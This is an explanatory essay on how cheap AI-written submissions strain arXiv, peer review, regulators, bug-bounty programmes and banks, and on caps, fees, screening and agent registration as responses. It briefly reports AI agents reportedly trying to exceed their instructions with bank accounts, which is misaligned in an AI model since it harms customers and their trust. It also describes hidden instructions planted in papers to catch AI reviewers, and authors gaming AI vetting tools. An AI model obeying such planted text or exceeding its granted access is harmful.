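arXiv is a free online archive where researchers post papers before peer review. Volunteer moderators check that each paper meets basic standards. They used to limit anyone who sent far more papers than a person could plausibly write, but Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains on arXiv's behalf that AI has made it unclear what that number is. The archive received 9,869 papers in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions had doubled in eight years and then doubled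 again in two.

Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado* (2026) puts the number of moderators at 150 to 300, which works out to roughly 135 to 270 papers each that September. Some papers are easy to reject, but somebody still has to open the file. One of arXiv's editors described a four-page paper with 50 subsections, some of which contained no text.

On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month as a stopgap. It still received a record 42,152 papers that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

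The record doesn't show that the cap failed. October has one more day than September, so the daily number of papers rose by only about 1%, compared with an average of nearly 3% a month over the previous two years. One month is too little to tell whether growth has slowed. The cap also affects only people who would have sent more than two papers. If 1,000 people had each planned to send five, it would have removed 3,000 papers, or about 7% of September's total.

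arXiv also had a narrower aim than reducing the total. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small proportion of authors were sending many poor papers and taking up too much of the moderators' time, which could delay other people's work by days or weeks. A better test of the cap would be whether those delays get shorter.

### Reviewers who use AI too

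AI research conferences rely on expert reviewers, who are usually unpaid. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that AAAI, one of the largest conferences, received nearly 29,000 papers for 2026, about twice as many as the year before, and tripled its reviewing committee to 28,000 people. Another, ICLR, received 19,814 papers and needed about 80,000 reviews, according to *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026).

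Overworked reviewers, like authors, can use AI to save effort. *Скандал в света на ИИ* (24 Chasa) reports that the detection company Pangram Labs checked 75,800 ICLR reviews and estimated that 21% were entirely AI-generated. Pangram also found that these reviews tended to give higher scores. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026) cites earlier research that found AI-assisted reviews at ICLR 2024 had influenced scores and acceptances.

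A third conference, ICML, strictly banned some of its reviewers from using AI, and hid instructions in the papers so that an AI given the file would put telltale phrases in its review. *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, a critical blog post, says that the organisers flagged about 800 reviews, checked every one by hand and rejected about 500 papers by the offending reviewers. Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* reports that they caught about 2% of authors. That is a minimum, because this method could miss anyone who didn't give the whole file to an AI.

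The blog post calls the exercise absurd because ICML had more than 33,000 submissions and the workload was pushing people towards AI. The reviewers had broken a rule they were working under, which is a fair reason to penalise them. But the trap took up more human time and did not reduce the workload.

### Comments to regulators and reports of software flaws

American regulators usually have to invite public comments on proposed rules and respond to the significant ones. The ease of submitting comments was already a problem before language models. In 2017 the US communications regulator received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. The New York attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. One college student used software to submit more than 7 million under invented names.

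Checking identities could have stopped that student. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, consider a harder hypothetical case in which every comment comes from a verified person but AI writes most of them. Officials have often treated a long, well-argued letter as a sign that the writer cares and knows the subject. If everyone can send one, officials may misjudge what the public wants even though nobody has cheated. The harm would depend on how the regulator used the comments. A regulator looking for new arguments needs to find each one only once. It would do better to commission a survey if it wanted to gauge public feeling.

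Software projects have had two problems with reports of security flaws, one of which is false reports. In mid-2025 Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, wrote that only about 5% of that year's reports had identified a real flaw. At that rate, volunteers have to investigate about 20 reports to find one real flaw. The project stopped paying rewards for reports in early 2026, which directly reduces the incentive to send reports that are unlikely to be right. If the reward falls from 100 to 5, for example, a report that costs 0.5 to write is again worth sending only if its chance of success is above 10%. But researchers who relied on the money may stop looking for flaws.

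Correct reports can also overwhelm maintainers. If AI tools find 200 real flaws a week and the maintainers can fix 50, the backlog grows by 150 a week, or 7,800 in a year. Discouraging people from reporting would then be a mistake, because attackers could still find the flaws. The maintainers need help fixing them, or at least deciding which to fix first.

### A customer's password in an agent's hands

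Banks have traditionally treated a correct password as good evidence that the customer is at the keyboard and means to make the payment. Some customers now give their passwords to AI agents. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* explains that an agent that logs in this way has all the customer's permissions and leaves no separate record of what it did. If a customer tells an agent to put some spare cash somewhere better and the agent moves the rent money, the bank sees an ordinary transfer made with the right password. As HotNews notes, a bank can't easily tell whether a customer asked for something or an agent misunderstood.

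In October 2026 JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Charles Schwab said they don't let outside agents log in as customers. Wells Fargo allowed agents at the customer's own risk, under new terms that treat everything an agent does as authorised. JPMorgan is introducing similar terms in January. These terms help settle who bears any loss, but the bank still won't know what the customer wanted.

There is little evidence of harm so far. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* says some agents reportedly tried to go beyond their instructions, but there were no confirmed reports of customers losing money. Each week, Schwab blocks only 10 to 20 attempts to move clients' money.

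Banks also have a financial reason to keep agents out, because they profit from customers who don't get round to moving their money. On $10,000, the average American current account pays $10 a year in interest (0.1%), while an agent could find accounts paying $330 or more (3.3%). The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* cites an estimate by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo that paying 3% on deposits that now earn nothing would cost three of the largest banks $47 billion a year, nearly half of their combined earnings.

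A bank would block transfers by agents if it feared either fraud or losing deposits, so the policy doesn't show which worry matters more. Several banks let approved services read balances but not move money, which is also consistent with either motive. If a bank let agents move savings to a competitor within limits set by the customer, that would be better evidence that its main concern was safety.

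### Caps and fees

Caps are simple and treat rich and poor alike, but they can be unfair in other ways. The Insider reports that arXiv counts rejected papers toward its cap, and counts a joint paper only against the person who uploads it. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around the limit by having different co-authors submit. A mathematician who works alone can't do this, and has to hold one paper back after finishing three in a month.

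A fee could exactly replace the effort that is no longer needed. In the first example, charging 9.5 would bring the total cost back to 10 and the threshold back to 10%. But it would also keep out people with good submissions and little money. A company would hardly notice a £10 fee to comment on a proposed rule, while someone on benefits might have to choose between commenting and buying food.

A deposit that senders get back when they succeed is gentler. If the deposit were 10, a submission would be worth sending when its chance of success was above about 9.5%, and successful senders would end up paying only their original 0.5. But the deposit would still shut out people who couldn't spare the money and some with unusual ideas that reviewers tend to reject. The institution would also need a rule against keeping deposits just to raise money.

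Freelancer.com combines caps and fees. In the period that Cui and colleagues studied, free members could make six bids a month, while $8.95 bought 100 bids. At about nine cents each, a bid for a $100 job was worth the fee even if it had only a one in 1,000 chance of winning, ignoring the time it took. The fee was therefore far too low to discourage hopeless bids, although the cap of six probably limited people who couldn't pay.

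### Letting machines do the first reading

An institution can also reduce the work of reviewing. Suppose a program screens the 400 submissions with almost no human effort, and people read only those it passes. The program rejects 90% of the 380 poor submissions but also one of the 20 good ones. The last row below shows the result if senders learn to fool the program and half of the poor submissions get through.

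| Situation | Submissions people read | Good ones found | Review cost per good one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 20 | 25 |
| After submissions rise | 400 | 20 | 100 |
| With a screening program | 57 | 19 | 15 |
| After senders learn to fool the program | 209 | 19 | 55 |

A program can save a lot of work even if senders often fool it. But like the bank's filter, it has agenda control, so if it rejects a good submission, nobody reads it. People should therefore read a random sample of what it rejects.

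AI may already be good enough to do more than screen. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid experts and found the AI reviews better on every measure they could construct. They also cite a comparison of 119 articles in BMJ Open, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. In another comparison they cite, of 40 cardiology manuscripts, editors preferred the AI reviews on five of seven criteria. The results may differ because the models, reviewers and definitions of a good review differed.

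A helpful review does not guarantee a reliable decision to accept or reject. *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026) describes a weakness that matters much more once authors have a reason to exploit it. An author who knows which program a journal uses could run it at home and revise the paper until it passes, without improving the research. AAAI took a cautious approach for 2026, adding one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers.

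### Proof of personhood and registered agents

Proof of personhood is any method of showing that an account belongs to a real person who has no other account, ideally without revealing who that person is. Some schemes scan people's eyes, while others rely on official documents or on existing members who vouch for new ones. Such proof would make per-person caps easier to enforce, since one person could no longer open 1,000 accounts to get around them.

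Proof of personhood would not show that the person wrote or even read what the account sent. It also wouldn't solve the banks' problem, because the agent logs in for a real customer who chose to share a password. People could also rent out their proof. The requirement would shut out some honest people, including those without documents or a suitable phone, those who don't want a company to scan their eyes, and whistleblowers who don't trust a promise of anonymity.

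arXiv has introduced a kind of vouching, though for someone's standing as a researcher. Since January 2026 new authors have needed an endorsement from an existing one, whereas previously an academic e-mail address was enough. This is a small obstacle for a doctoral student with a well-known supervisor and a much larger one for somebody working outside universities.

Customers could register their agents, giving each one its own identity and limits, instead of proving that no machine is involved. For example, a baker could let an agent pay a flour mill up to £500 a week and do nothing else. The agent might still order the wrong flour, but it couldn't empty the account. The bank would know which payments the agent had made and could cut it off without locking out the baker.

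An agent that identifies itself is also easier to block. Amazon shut out Meta's personal agent, Muse, in September 2026, and HotNews reports that Amazon complained, among other things, that Muse didn't identify itself as automated. Meta is now developing a way for agents to identify themselves, but developers will have little reason to use it if websites block agents that do. Registration could also shut out small developers and people who run their own agents, especially if banks and shops that offer competing assistants decide who may register.

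### People whom the old cost kept out

Effort was never a fair filter, because it favoured people with free time, a good education and confidence in the official language. It also protected institutions from justified complaints as well as frivolous ones. Cigna, for example, expected few patients to appeal against its batches of denials. Suppose an appeal over a $350 test costs a patient $200 in time and lost wages. The appeal is worth making only if the chance of winning is above 57%. If AI cuts the cost to $10, the threshold falls to about 3%, and a patient with an even chance of winning will now appeal.

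Cigna would then have more letters to read, but many of them would be right. In the first example, the cost of finding each good submission quadrupled because the number of good ones stayed at 20. If that number had also quadrupled, to 80, the cost would have stayed at 25. The institution would need a bigger budget, but only because people with good cases had previously stayed away. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues write mostly about the dangers, but they accept that easier participation may also make new kinds of institution possible.

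On Freelancer.com, workers who had never been hired on the site sent 13% of applications before ChatGPT and 21% afterwards. Those who had written the least tailored cover letters gained the most from the site's AI tool. But employers responded by giving more weight to work history, which newcomers don't have. Work history is also a poor substitute for a tailored letter as a signal of ability, since Galdin and Silbert estimate that the characteristics employers can see, including reputation, explain only about 3% of the differences in ability. Newcomers can therefore apply for more jobs but may find it harder to show their ability.

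The baker's bank could stop relying on written plans and send an officer to look at the oven, the accounts and the morning queue. AI can't easily fake those, but checking them would shift effort from applicants to the bank. To save money, the bank might visit only businesses it already knew, which would leave a baker opening a first shop worse off than when a good plan was enough.
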